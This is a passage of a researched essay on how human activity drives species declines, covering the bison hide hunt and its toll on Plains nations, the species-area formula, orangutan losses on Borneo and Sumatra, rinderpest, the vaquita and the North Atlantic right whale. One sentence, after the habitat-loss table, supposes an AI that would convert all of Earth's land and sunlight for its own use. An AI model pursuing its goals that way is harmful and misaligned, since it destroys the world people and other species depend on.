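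The historian David Smits argues that the Army had a policy of exterminating the bison and passed it on through secret orders. According to a columnist in Connect Savannah, Smits noted that General Philip Sheridan, who commanded the Army on the plains, preferred to give orders aloud when a matter might prove embarrassing. Dobak objected that Smits relied on private recollections and that "memoirists are not under oath". The columnist finds this objection weak but admits that written evidence is missing. Taylor makes the better objection that Smits's stories involve soldiers killing tens or hundreds of bison at a time. Spoken orders could explain why nobody has found documents, but killings on that scale don't account for the millions of bison that died.

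The most famous evidence against the Army is a speech that was probably invented. Sheridan supposedly told the Texas legislature in 1875 to drop a bill protecting bison and instead give every hide hunter a bronze medal with a dead buffalo on one side and "a discouraged Indian" on the other. The story comes from a 1907 memoir by John Cook, a former hunter. In an extract from the memoir, *Gen. Philip Sheridan Before the 1875 Texas Legislature*, Cook introduces the scene with "so the story goes". *Academic scare of my life!* (2019), a post on Greg's History Blog by a biographer of Hornaday, reports that no other source confirms the story and that the historian Dan Flores has rejected it. Popular histories repeated the speech for decades, and the biographer admits quoting it in a master's thesis.

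Even without the speech, there is good evidence that officials wanted the bison gone. The Army was struggling to defeat people who lived on bison, so unlike the hide hunters, it would have gained if the animals had vanished overnight. The generals' interest was therefore closer to that of ranchers who wanted wolves removed, except that the generals didn't need to offer a bounty because the leather trade was already paying for the killing. The demand for hides explains why so many bison died so quickly, and the officials' wish to be rid of the animals helps explain why nobody stepped in.

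### Drought, horses and the robe trade

The bison herds were shrinking before anyone could sell a hide for leather. According to the National Park Service, which draws on Flores, the southern plains had unusually good rain for the first four decades of the nineteenth century and began to dry out around 1846. Horses, which had been spreading north from New Mexico since the late 1600s, made hunting far easier and competed with bison for grass and water. Isenberg writes that settlers' livestock on the trails west then damaged the valleys of the Platte and Arkansas rivers, and that domestic animals also brought diseases.

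Peace between Native nations made things worse for the bison. In 1840, partly because bison were getting scarce, the Comanches and Kiowas made peace with the Cheyennes and Arapahos. All four nations now hunted in the Arkansas valley, which had been a boundary between enemies. The peace also gave the Comanches and Kiowas access to a trading fort where they could sell bison robes. Farther north, traders were sending 200,000 to 300,000 robes a year down the Missouri by 1850.

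In Canada, hunting of this kind wiped out a herd without hide hunters. From the 1820s the Métis, people of mixed Native and European descent, organised large yearly hunts from the Red River. The Hudson's Bay Company bought pemmican, a mixture of dried meat, fat and fruit, to feed its boat crews, and by the 1860s it wanted more than 100 tons a year. The Canadian plains bison were gone by 1879, before American hide hunters had moved north into Montana. But that herd was relatively small, and wiping it out took more than fifty years.

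A more radical view is that hunters didn't kill most of the bison. Stoneberg Holt (2019), in *Response to "A Rebuttal to 'Reinterpreting the 1882 Bison Population Collapse'"*, argues that the recorded kills are too few to account for the herd, so disease must have killed many. The records are poor. In the 1870s Colonel Richard Dodge asked three railways how many hides they had carried, and only one answered. Dodge multiplied its figures by three to cover the others, then multiplied again to allow for animals that escaped wounded or whose hides rotted.

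| Year | Hides carried by the one railway | Dead bison per hide shipped | Resulting estimate of bison killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1872 | 165,721 | 3 | 1.49 million |
| 1873 | 251,443 | 2 | 1.51 million |
| 1874 | 42,289 | 1.25 | 0.16 million |

This comes to a little over 3 million for the three years, and Dodge's count stops five years before the end of the southern hunt. Taylor instead subtracted an estimate of cattle hides from all American hide exports, which gave about 6 million bison hides between 1871 and 1883, from almost 9 million dead animals. As a check, Taylor looked at the import records of countries that bought American hides. Between 1872 and 1879, the American share of untanned hide imports rose by nearly five percentage points in Britain and France, where it had been close to zero. There was no such surge in Canada, where tanners are not known to have had the new process.

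If 10 to 15 million bison were alive at the start, Taylor's figure leaves between 1 and 6 million deaths to explain, and more once we count the calves born in those years. American tanneries, the robe trade and hunting for meat would account for some of these deaths, and disease may account for others. Taylor had to guess at both the cattle hides and the waste, so the gap is too uncertain to show whether there was an epidemic.

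The timing is stronger evidence that hide hunting caused the collapse. Bison disappeared from Kansas within a few years after hides began to fetch a price, then from Texas as the hunters moved south, and then from Montana after the hunters arrived there. Drought, horses and the robe trade had been reducing the American herds for decades, but never so suddenly. Isenberg, who gives the environment a large role in the decline, still concludes that the bison would not have come close to extinction without human hunters. Taylor suspects that without the droughts, the hide hunt would simply have lasted longer.

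### The nations that lived on bison

The price of a hide reflected what a tannery would pay for leather, not what the animal was worth to the people who ate its meat, made its skin into clothes and lodges, and cut tools from its bones. Those people lost the most when the bison were gone, and many of them had no way of knowing why the herds had disappeared. *They Regard Their Passing As Wakan* (Ostler 1999) examines how the Western Sioux explained the disappearance, using the word *wakan*, which can mean "incomprehensible". White Americans would have pointed to railways, rifles, greed, government policy and the market for hides.

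To measure the loss, Feir and colleagues counted a nation as exposed to the slaughter if its homeland overlapped with the range that bison still occupied in 1870 and anthropologists had recorded bison as one of its main foods. Geography alone would have been misleading, because some nations, such as the Mandan, lived among dense herds in what is now North Dakota but were mostly farmers. The study compared the exposed nations with nations that had never relied on bison.

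Feir and colleagues' earliest evidence is the heights of about 15,000 Native Americans, measured by the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team around the end of the nineteenth century. Among people born before 1870, those from the bison nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than those from the comparison group, and among the tallest people in the world. Feir and colleagues then compared people born before and after 1886, by which time even the preserved meat from the last hunts had run out. The bison nations had lost about 2.5 centimetres relative to the comparison group, nearly their whole advantage.

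This method assumes that heights in the two groups would have followed the same trend if the bison had survived. The trends were similar among people born before the slaughter, which supports the assumption. A harder problem is that Boas could measure only survivors. If the children who died would have been short, the true loss was greater than the loss measured among survivors. Under one set of assumptions about who died, Feir and colleagues estimate the true loss at between 1.8 and 4 centimetres.

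In the 1900 census, child mortality was about 16 percentage points higher in the bison nations than in the other nations, among children of mothers born after the slaughter began. Girls also made up an unusually large share of the children born in those years, a sign of hunger, because male fetuses and newborn boys are more likely to die when their mothers are badly nourished. Working-age men were 17 to 30 percentage points less likely to report an occupation, depending on the estimate. The census evidence is weaker than the evidence on height, because it has no figures from before the slaughter and the two groups of nations may have differed in other ways.

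The gap in income has lasted to the present. Between 1945 and 2019, income per person on the reservations of bison nations averaged 28% less than on those of nations that had never relied on bison. The simplest version of the comparison puts the gap at 25%, or about $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars. Average income on the reservations was only $11,781. Feir and colleagues tested whether differences in farmland, the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, self-government or the Dawes Act, which broke up reservations into private plots, could explain the gap. None did, but an unmeasured difference could still be responsible for part of it.

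They argue that the poverty lasted because the bison nations had few ways to adapt. Native people generally needed a government agent's permission to leave a reservation, and many did not gain a secure right to move until well into the twentieth century. Raising cattle would have suited people who knew grassland and horses, but starting took money, and some agents opposed it. Farming was almost the only work the government would support, and many of these nations had little experience of it. Bison nations with better access to credit in 1870 were more likely to move into other industries, and their incomes have since come closer to those of the comparison group.

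## Land taken for farms and livestock

Ranchers and farmers took over the Great Plains after hide hunters had killed most of the bison, so the bison would probably have lost most of their land even if nobody had wanted their hides. Habitat conversion can wipe out a species even if nobody wants to kill or sell it.

### How a population dies out without hunters

Some animals die when people clear the land. Many others move into nearby habitat where others of their species already live. The remaining trees bear no more fruit than before, so some of the newcomers and residents go hungry and the females breed less. Fences do similar harm to grazing herds by cutting them off from water or winter pasture. Livestock also eat the grass that wild herds need, as cattle did on the plains.

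The habitat that remains is usually in pieces, and a small, isolated group can die out by chance even when it has enough food. Suppose 500 animals are split into 25 separate groups of 20. If a group raises only five young before its older females stop breeding, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five will be the same sex, and the group will then die out. This should happen to one or two of the 25 groups. In an undivided population of 500, five young of the same sex in one area would not matter, because they could find mates elsewhere.

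Small groups also become inbred. A population with N breeding adults loses roughly 1/(2N) of its genetic variation in each generation. Over ten generations, a population with 500 breeding adults loses about 1%, while one with 20 loses about 22%. As more relatives mate, more young inherit the same harmful gene from both parents and die early. The group shrinks, which speeds up the inbreeding.

This can take a long time. Mongabay's *Bornean orangutan declared critically endangered as forests shrink* (2016) describes "zombie" populations of orangutans that can last for decades in damaged or isolated forest that may be unable to sustain them. An orangutan can live for about fifty years, and a female usually gives birth only once every seven or eight years. People can therefore keep seeing adults in a patch of forest long after the group has stopped raising enough young to replace them.

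### Farmland and the weight of mammals

Farms and pasture cover about 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of the world's ice-free land. Our World in Data's *Wild mammals have declined by 85% since the rise of humans* (2021) reports that the total has fallen from 4.9 billion in 2000. Because yields have risen, the farmland needed per person has more than halved since 1960. Over the previous 10,000 years, people removed a third of the world's forests and much of its wild grassland.

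Ecologists often measure changes in animal populations by biomass, the combined weight of all living members of a group. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36% of the weight of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. Cattle alone account for 38%. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, a 2025 paper in Nature Communications, traced the change over time. The figures below combine its estimates, as reported by Our World in Data and the Weizmann Institute in Israel, with the institute's 2023 estimate for wild land mammals. The figures for sea mammals come from subtraction.

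| Million tonnes | 1850 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and domestic mammals | 200 | 1,100 |
| Wild mammals on land | 50 | 20 |
| Wild mammals at sea | 150 | 40 |

The institute estimates that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen 70% since 1850, from about 200 million to 60 million tonnes. But roughly 110 million of the 140 million tonnes lost were at sea, where whalers killed the animals for their bodies and clearing land for farms was not a cause. On land, the fall was about 60%, and hunters caused part of that too. Our World in Data warns that the 1850 figure for wild land mammals is highly uncertain.

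The longer-term decline of about 85%, which starts 100,000 years ago, is also poor evidence about farming. Much of the early loss came before anyone farmed, and hunting was probably the main cause. The starting point is largely guesswork. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for repeating such figures without the scientists' warnings.

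Since 1850 the total mass of wild land mammals has fallen by perhaps 30 million tonnes, while that of humans and their animals has grown by about 900 million, so livestock did not simply replace wild animals kilogram for kilogram. Fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops let farmers feed far more animals per hectare than wild grass did.

### Losing most of a habitat and losing all of it

Ecologists who count species on islands or in plots of different sizes find that larger areas hold more species, but not in proportion. The usual formula is

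S = c × A^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is the number of species in one unit of area, and z sets how quickly the number rises as the area grows. If people shrink a habitat from A to a smaller area a, the share of species that eventually remains is (a / A)^z. With z = 0.25, a common choice, losing 90% of the area leaves 0.1^0.25, or about 56% of the species, so 44% die out.

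| Habitat lost | Species eventually lost |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% |

Losing the first half of a habitat eliminates 16% of its original species, and losing the last hundredth eliminates 32%. Converting most of a habitat can therefore leave many species alive, but converting the rest kills all those that live nowhere else. People have so far used a bit over a third of the land for farming, but an AI that had a use for all of Earth's land and sunlight would convert the last hundredth too.

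The percentages depend heavily on z. With z at 0.15, losing 90% of a habitat would eliminate 29% of its species instead of 44%. The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that the method itself overstates extinctions. Ecologists draw the curve by recording how much area they have searched when they first find each species. A species dies out only when people destroy the last place where it lives, which usually takes far more area than finding it did. If deer live all over a plain, someone who searches 1% of it will probably find one, but clearing the other 99% won't remove them all.

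The usual reply is that this applies only to species that vanish as soon as the land is cleared. The last hundredth of the plain may hold only a dozen deer, which can easily die out over the next fifty years from bad luck and inbreeding. A count made soon after the clearing therefore can't settle the argument. The floodplain of the Kinabatangan river, in the Malaysian part of Borneo, had lost more than 80% of its forest when *The Costs of Exclusion* described it, yet wildlife was still remarkably abundant in what remained. The formula gives an eventual loss of a third of the species, and some of those may still have been living there in populations that were bound to die out.

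The formula also treats all species alike, but large mammals are at greater risk because a small patch holds only a few of them. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compared the medium-sized and large mammals now living at 73 sites in the dry forests of northeastern Brazil with those that a model suggests once lived there. Counting one animal of each species, the average combined weight fell from 390 to 90 kilograms, mostly because the biggest species had gone. Of 51 species, 37 had lost more than half their range. The comparison cannot separate the effects of clearing from those of hunting, which also affects large animals most.

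### Where Borneo's orangutans died

Borneo lost 39% of its rainforest between 1973 and 2010, according to *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times*. Orangutans live in trees and eat mostly fruit, so forest clearing is a plausible main cause of their decline. Voigt, Wich and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans* by comparing where orangutans disappeared with where people had changed the land.

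Orangutans are hard to see, so researchers count the nests of branches they build to sleep in. To turn nests into animals, they divide the number of nests per square kilometre by

p × r × t

where p is the share of orangutans that build nests, r is the number of nests each one builds in a day, and t is how many days a nest lasts before it falls apart. Hadi, Siregar and colleagues (2026), in *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, used 0.89 for p and 1.8 for r. They put t at 143 days in some lowland forest and 285 in peat swamp. One orangutan therefore corresponds to about 229 nests in the first kind of forest and 456 in the second, and a wrong value for t can easily double or halve a population.

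A constant error in t, the time a nest takes to fall apart, would affect the totals but not the trend. Voigt and colleagues gathered records of 36,555 nests, seen from the ground or from helicopters along 4,316 kilometres of survey lines. Between 1999 and 2015, the average fell from 22.5 nests per kilometre to 10.1. Faster decay could explain this drop only if nests had started falling apart twice as fast, and the researchers found no sign of that. They used a statistical model to fill in the unsurveyed areas and estimated that Borneo lost 148,500 orangutans in those 16 years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 48,100 to 252,300.

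They then used satellite maps to sort the losses by what had happened to the land. The last row is the total minus the first two rows.

| Land between 1999 and 2015 | Fall in orangutans | Number lost | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared or turned into plantations | 63–75% | 14,000 | 9% |
| Primary forest and selectively logged forest | 49–56% | 100,000 | 67% |
| Everything else, such as regrowth and older plantations | – | 34,500 | 23% |

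Orangutans fared worst where the forest was cleared, but relatively few of them lived there. In the early years, companies mostly planted on land that was already degraded. Two thirds of the orangutan losses were in forest that was still standing, though loggers had taken the most valuable trees from some of it.

Voigt and colleagues think people killed most of the orangutans that vanished from standing forest. They infer this mainly by elimination, since nobody has found an epidemic like the Ebola outbreaks among African apes. Their own model gives the idea little direct support. It found no link between orangutan numbers and the estimate of killing, which was based on interviews with villagers. It did find a link with human population density, possibly because of hunting.

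Clearing may also have caused more than 9% of the losses, because an orangutan that is driven out by clearing and starves in nearby forest is counted as a loss in standing forest. Voigt and colleagues mention crowding by displaced animals as one reason why they found slightly more orangutans near recently cleared land, but they did not estimate how many of the displaced animals later died.

### From clearing to killing

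Habitat conversion can give people a reason to remove an animal as a threat when they had none before. An orangutan in deep forest does a farmer no harm, but if he plants oil palms or fruit trees where it used to feed, it becomes a pest and he would gain from its disappearance. *Disease Risk and Conservation Implications of Orangutan Translocations* describes the sequence: clearing drives orangutans out or puts crops within their reach, they eat the crops, and people often injure or kill them.

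The best evidence on how often this happens comes from a survey in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. For *Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia* (2011), Meijaard, Buchori and colleagues interviewed 6,983 people in 687 villages in 2008 and 2009. The interviewers kept only people who could tell an orangutan from similar primates in photographs.

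Villagers were more likely to report crop raiding by orangutans if their land included rice fields or plantations of oil palm or pulpwood, although the link with oil palm was weak. Among people who had seen orangutans near their village, 23% of those who reported conflict over crops had killed one, compared with 7% of the others. Conflict may not explain the whole difference, because people who spent more time in the forest were also more likely to have killed an orangutan and may also have had more conflict with orangutans.

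The same interviews show that most killing had other causes. In *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans* (Davis, Mengersen and colleagues, 2013), 143 villagers admitted to killing at least one orangutan and gave a reason. Of these, 56% cited food and 27% gave a reason connected with conflict, more often fear or self-defence than crops. The study estimates that, within the respondents' hunting lifetimes, people in Kalimantan killed 13,000 to 29,000 orangutans over conflicts and 26,000 to 42,000 for other reasons. Conflict therefore accounts for between a quarter and half of the killing, and most of the rest is harvest.

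The two kinds of killing also happened in different places. Meijaard and colleagues found most of the crop raiding in the lowlands, where only fragments of forest remain, and the highest rates of killing in fairly intact upland forest. Some of the hunting for meat may still be a result of clearing. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* (Santika, Ancrenaz and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that villagers tend to hunt orangutans more as the forest around their villages shrinks and farmland grows. That is hard to reconcile with the high killing rates in the uplands, unless roads and logging camps were bringing hunters there. Meijaard and colleagues did find more killing near logging concessions.

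Orangutans breed so slowly that a population will eventually die out if people kill more than about 1% of its females a year. Meijaard and colleagues put the rate at 0.9 to 3.6%, but they divided the number of females killed by the number of all orangutans, male and female, which makes the rate too low. They also assumed a population of 42,500 for the whole of Kalimantan. If Voigt and colleagues are right that 40,700 were still living in one part of Kalimantan in 2015, that population figure is too low, which makes the rate too high. The two errors may roughly cancel out.

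### Newer counts

In 2016 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main list of threatened species, estimated that Borneo had about 105,000 orangutans and could have only 47,000 by 2025. Meijaard, quoted in the Taipei Times (2018), put the number at 75,000 to 100,000 and said nobody knew how many lived in plantations and burned forest. The uncertainty is partly good news, because orangutans proved more adaptable than researchers had thought and often walk on the ground.

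Some protected populations are holding steady or growing. Officials in the Malaysian state of Sarawak say its orangutan population has stabilised at around 2,000 (*Wild orangutan population in Sarawak stable at 2,000*, Sarawak Tribune). *Orangutan population improving at Sungai Menyang Special Conservation Area, says WWF-Malaysia* (The Star, 2026) reports a rise from 115 to 167 at one Sarawak site in about a decade. That is nearly 4% a year, which is very fast for orangutans, so some of the additional animals may have moved in from elsewhere or been missed in the first count.

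On Sumatra, Hadi and colleagues repeated a 2011 survey and estimated that Sumatran orangutans in the area both surveys covered had declined by 19.5% by 2023, to about 11,000. They report that forest loss explains 76% of the variation in decline between 11 populations, including three of the closely related Tapanuli orangutan. That result depends almost entirely on Tripa, a swamp forest that lost half its trees, mostly to oil palm. The team had no permit to survey Tripa, so they estimated its 75% decline with a model that predicts orangutan numbers from forest cover. Without Tripa, the published figures for the other ten populations show forest loss explaining only about 13% of the variation. The Sumatran orangutan's range lost less than 5% of its forest in those years, about a quarter of the percentage decline in orangutans. As on Borneo, something besides clearing must have been killing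 them or stopping them from breeding.

In September 2026, fires were burning in habitat that holds 52% of Borneo's orangutans, including 13 of the 20 largest populations, according to IUCN figures in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesian wildfires threaten critically-endangered orangutan* (2026). People in Indonesia often clear land with fire because it is cheap, and in a dry year the fire spreads into forest that nobody meant to clear.

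## Animals killed as a side effect

An animal's death counts as a side effect only if it serves no purpose for the people who cause it and they would have acted the same way if the species had never existed. For example, if a farmer burns a field and the fire spreads into the forest beside it, any orangutans it kills die as a side effect. The farmer gains nothing from the fire spreading and would have lit it even if no orangutan had ever lived there.

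### Poison meant for wolves

Strychnine kills almost any bird or mammal that eats it. The carcasses that Montana's wolfers poisoned to kill wolves also killed coyotes, foxes, eagles, ravens and dogs. The wolfers could sell the fox and coyote fur, so those deaths were partly harvest. They had no use for dead eagles, and would have poisoned the same carcasses whether or not eagles lived there.

The wolfer also knew about the eagles, because he found them near the bait when he came back for his wolves. He carried on because their deaths did him no harm, so he was indifferent to them in the strict sense. Killing dogs, unlike killing eagles, could be dangerous, because Native people on the plains lost their dogs to the bait and hated the wolfers for it.

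The swift fox, which is about the size of a cat, had disappeared from the Canadian prairies by the 1930s. Biologists usually blame poison along with trapping and ploughing, but nobody knows how much each contributed. Ranchers went on poisoning coyotes long after the wolves had gone. In 1972, the year after poisoned bait killed more than 20 eagles in Wyoming, President Richard Nixon banned such poisons on federal land.

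### Rinderpest

Rinderpest was a disease of cattle and other hoofed animals, caused by a relative of the measles virus. Historians usually trace the great African epidemic to infected cattle brought to what is now Eritrea in about 1887, probably to feed the Italian army. The disease crossed the Zambezi in 1896 and soon reached the Cape. In many districts it killed 80 to 90% of the cattle. Ethiopian farmers lost the oxen that pulled their ploughs, and perhaps a third of the country's people died in the famine that followed. Buffalo, giraffes, wildebeest and several other kinds of antelope also died in enormous numbers, although nobody counted them.

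The army wanted beef and would have imported the same cattle even if Africa had had no buffalo. The harm seems to have come from partial ignorance. Europeans had known for more than a century that sick cattle spread rinderpest, but whoever bought these animals probably didn't know they were infected, since an army that depended on cattle had no reason to bring in a disease that killed them. Once the disease was spreading, governments in southern Africa tried to save cattle by putting up long fences, shooting exposed herds and paying for research on inoculation.

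An epidemic usually eases as fewer animals are left to infect, and it dies out once each sick animal infects fewer than one other on average. A species loses this protection when it shares a disease with a more common species. Buffalo could catch rinderpest again from cattle no matter how few buffalo survived, and herders kept rebuilding their cattle herds.

The Serengeti, a grassland in Tanzania and Kenya, provides good evidence that cattle were the source of rinderpest in wildebeest. Around 1960, vets began vaccinating cattle nearby. Nobody vaccinated the wildebeest, but the disease disappeared from them within a few years, and their numbers rose from about 250,000 in 1961 to more than 1.3 million in the late 1970s. Better rainfall explains part of the later growth. Cattle owners had wanted the vaccine for their own animals, so its benefit to the wildebeest was a side effect, as the harm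 from the disease had been. The last known outbreak was in 2001, and the United Nations declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011.

### The vaquita

The vaquita is a porpoise about a metre and a half long that lives only at the northern end of the Gulf of California, in Mexico. Fishing crews there don't try to catch vaquitas, but vaquitas get tangled and drown in their gillnets, which are walls of nylon mesh that catch fish by the gills. Some crews fish for shrimp or ordinary fish, and others fish illegally for the totoaba, a large endangered fish. A totoaba's swim bladder can fetch up to $10,000 in Asia, according to Martinez and Morland (2026), in *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area*.

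Mexico's government has had scientific advice about the nets for more than 25 years. In February 1999, CIRVA, the international committee of scientists that advises the government on the vaquita, called for immediate research into replacements for gillnets. In 2004 it described a ban on gillnets as "the minimum action required", while accepting that fishermen would suffer hardship (CIRVA, 2026).

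| Year | Vaquitas | What Mexico did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | About 600 | Agreed on a refuge in 2005 and a wider rescue plan in 2008 |
| 2014 | Just under 100 | Banned most gillnets for two years from 2015 |
| 2015 | About 60 | Set a gillnet ban covering 11,106 km² in 2020 |
| 2021 | 5 to 15 | Began sinking concrete blocks with hooks in 2022 |
| 2025 | At least 7 to 10 | Cut the ban area to 1,562 km² in October 2026 |

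The 2014 estimate is from Mongabay (2015), the 2015 estimate is from CIRVA, and the 2021 estimate is from *A global meta-analysis of gillnet bycatch of toothed whales*, which attributes the decline to nets, not inbreeding.

The 2008 plan was to buy out or retrain fishermen, develop new gear and enforce the existing bans. Mongabay reports that enforcement stayed lax and that the vaquita population fell by 18.5% a year between 2011 and 2013. *Decline towards extinction of Mexico's vaquita porpoise (Phocoena sinus)* reports that the vaquita clicks picked up by microphones fell faster, by 34% a year from 2011 to 2015, with a range of 21 to 48%.

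The emergency ban of 2015 cost $74 million in compensation to fishermen. The IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *President of Mexico launches plan to save the vaquita* cites reports that, within days of the launch, 85 gillnet boats set out from San Felipe and more than 20 were fishing inside the refuge. Because the scheme paid fishermen to stop fishing, anyone who could fish unnoticed could keep both the money and the catch. That December, CIRVA recommended paying fishermen to switch to gear that was safer for vaquitas instead.

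The government had tested and authorised a safer net for shrimp, a small trawl, but few crews used it. Trials of other gear often took place where there were few fish to catch, and gillnetters sometimes got in the way. Most fishing permits in the area are now for small trawls, yet CIRVA says that people rarely see one in use. Official shrimp landings still rose from about 155 tonnes in 2019 to 1,080 tonnes in 2023. CIRVA concludes that most of the shrimp probably came from gillnets, which would mean that the government was counting illegal catches in its own statistics. Observers also saw inspectors check boats loaded with gillnets and let them go to sea.

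The navy sank concrete blocks with hooks that snag gillnets, the only measure that CIRVA says has effectively protected vaquitas. It needs little cooperation from anyone, because a crew that sets a gillnet there risks losing it. Gillnetting in the small "Zero Tolerance Area" fell by 90%, according to the IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *New Findings Reveal Vaquitas Outside Protected Areas Following May 2024 Survey*. But the blocks protect only 12% of the vaquita's 2015 range, even with an extension, according to *Vaquita Research Campaign 2025* (Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, 2025). A fifth of the team's sightings in September 2025 were outside the protected area.

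The same survey gives some reason for hope. The observers agreed on a 67% probability that they had seen between 7 and 10 different vaquitas, including at least one calf. Two years earlier the corresponding range was 8 to 12. If the population had still been falling by 45% a year, as scientists once estimated, those 8 to 12 would have dropped to between 2 and 4. The blocks can't explain all of the improvement, because surveys in 2019 and 2021 had already suggested that the decline was slowing.

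In October 2026 Mexico made the area where gillnets are banned 86% smaller. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the change would protect wildlife and let fishermen make a better living. Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who chairs CIRVA, defended it to Martinez and Morland as practical, comparing it to looking for a lost ring where you lost it instead of searching the whole house. *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) replies that the government is making illegal fishing normal because it failed to stop it. It also notes that boats will not have to carry satellite trackers for another year.

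Rojas-Bracho has a good point about water that nobody patrols and where nobody has detected a vaquita for years, but it is a weaker defence of the area Mexico chose. In June 2025 CIRVA had broadly agreed to shrink the ban area to 4,884 km², but that is three times the size of the new one, and its support depended on better enforcement.

Many people object to the killing of vaquitas, including some who live in the fishing towns. Seventeen young people from San Felipe joined the 2025 survey as trainee observers, and local fishermen helped collect the sound recordings, though other fishermen had removed the recorders in earlier years. A crew that gives up its gillnets loses income every season, while the benefit goes mostly to people who want the species to survive but have never been to the Gulf. Those people could pay the crews to stop, and Mexico partly did so on their behalf, but payment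 works only if someone can check that the nets stay out of the water.

### Why becoming rare does not help

Scarcity can protect a hunted animal, since bounty hunters stop once the animals are too few to cover their costs. Gillnet crews have a stopping point too, but it depends on the number of shrimp or totoaba. Suppose that crews set E nets a year, that each net has a chance k of drowning any given vaquita, and that births, less natural deaths, would otherwise make the population grow by a share b each year. If V vaquitas are alive, the yearly change is roughly

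(b − k × E) × V

The number of nets, E, does not depend on V. As long as k × E is larger than b, the population shrinks by the same percentage every year, however small it gets.

In an invented example, a population of 600 vaquitas would grow by 4% a year without nets, but nets kill 24% of them each year. The population therefore falls by 20% a year, to 64 after ten years and 7 after twenty. The nets drown 144 vaquitas in the first year and about 15 in the eleventh. A crew that sold vaquitas would have lost nearly 90% of its income by the eleventh year and probably found other work, while a shrimp crew would have noticed no difference.

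The deaths also become harder to notice as the population shrinks. When 7 vaquitas are left, the nets in this example drown one or two a year across all the boats in the Gulf. Each death matters most at this stage, but almost no fisherman has ever caught a vaquita.

The percentage killed can fall if the last animals live where crews set few nets, because that lowers k. This may partly explain why the vaquita's decline slowed. The target fish could also run out first. Totoaba are themselves critically endangered, but a swim bladder sells for thousands of dollars, so a crew needs to catch very few to make a trip worthwhile. Even if the totoaba disappeared, other crews would still set nets for shrimp.

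### The North Atlantic right whale

Whalers hunted the North Atlantic right whale close to extinction because it swam near the shore, floated when dead and yielded a lot of oil. The hunting mostly ended in the 1930s. The whales now die mainly when ships hit them or they get caught in fishing gear, especially the ropes that connect lobster and crab traps to buoys. An entangled whale may drown, or drag the gear for months and slowly weaken.

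The North Atlantic right whale population fell by about a quarter between 2010 and 2020, from about 480. ABC News' *Rare North Atlantic right whale population drops, alarming scientists* (2026) gives the latest estimate as 382, of which only 73 are reproductive females. *Population size estimation of North Atlantic right whales from 1990-2024* put the number at the start of 2024 at 384, with a range of 375 to 394. When New England Aquarium (2025) announced that figure, it also revised the previous year's estimate. A change of a few whales therefore means little, but the population is clearly not recovering quickly. Even a very good year, with more than 20 calves, adds only 5 or 6% to the population, and about 20 deaths cancel that out.

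The remedy for collisions between ships and right whales is to slow the ships down. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Reducing Vessel Strikes to North Atlantic Right Whales* (2026), the whales are easy to hit because they spend so much time at or near the surface. Halving a ship's speed cuts the energy of a collision to about a quarter and gives the whale more time to get away. Since 2008, most vessels of 65 feet or longer have had to travel at 10 knots or less in certain areas off the U.S. east coast during certain seasons. A ship that would otherwise travel at 20 knots loses an hour for every 20 nautical miles.

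Unlike the gillnet ban, this rule has mostly worked. NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale Speed Zone Dashboard* (2026) reports high overall compliance, and Ferrari (2026) says in *Speed Limits for Ships Protect Endangered Right Whales From Vessel Strikes* that the speed limits have reduced deaths. Large ships broadcast their positions automatically, so officials can detect speeding remotely. A shipping company can also obey the rule and still deliver its cargo, but a Mexican crew may have no practical way to catch its fish without a gillnet.

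But the 2008 rule covered the places where whales were in danger at the time. As the ocean warmed, the tiny animals that right whales eat moved, and the whales followed them into waters with no protection from ships or fishing gear. In 2022 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) proposed extending the speed limit to more places and to many smaller boats. It withdrew the proposal in January 2025 after strong opposition from boaters and the boat industry.

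Lobster crews bear the cost of preventing entanglement more directly. Regulators have closed some fishing grounds for part of the year and required ropes that a whale can break more easily. Engineers have also developed traps whose buoys stay on the seabed until the crew releases them with a sound signal, but this equipment costs far more than a rope. Lobster crews gain nothing from catching a whale, which can wreck their gear. They argue that they already follow some of the strictest conservation rules in the world and that more rules could put them out of business.

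Congress has largely taken their side. In 2022 it paused new right whale rules for the lobster and crab fisheries until 2028, and the House of Representatives has since voted to extend the pause to 2035. ABC News' *Endangered right whales could wait almost a decade for new US protections* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Jared Golden of Maine, as saying "We just need more time". A lobster industry representative points out that the existing rules would stay in force, but whales still die too often under those rules for the population to recover.

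The speed limit may change as well. According to Trade Only Today's *Vessel Speed Rule Addressed in Executive Order* (2026), NOAA is considering replacing the seasonal limits with different protected areas and with technology that helps boats avoid whales. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to use such technology, and boat builders welcomed the order. If the technology works well, boats could keep their speed without leaving the whales worse off. But it would not protect whales it fails to detect, as a speed limit does.

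## How much each cause contributed when several acted together

Many species, including the North Atlantic right whale and the Bornean orangutan, have declined for more than one reason. Anyone who claims that a species died out as a side effect first needs a way to divide responsibility among the causes.

### How researchers divide responsibility

Some researchers build a simulation of a population, check that it reproduces the known history, remove one cause and run it again. If the simulated animals survive without hunting, hunting was necessary for the extinction, at least in the model. This works even for extinctions that nobody recorded. But it tests only the causes the modellers thought to include, and they often have to guess at birth rates and how many animals were killed.

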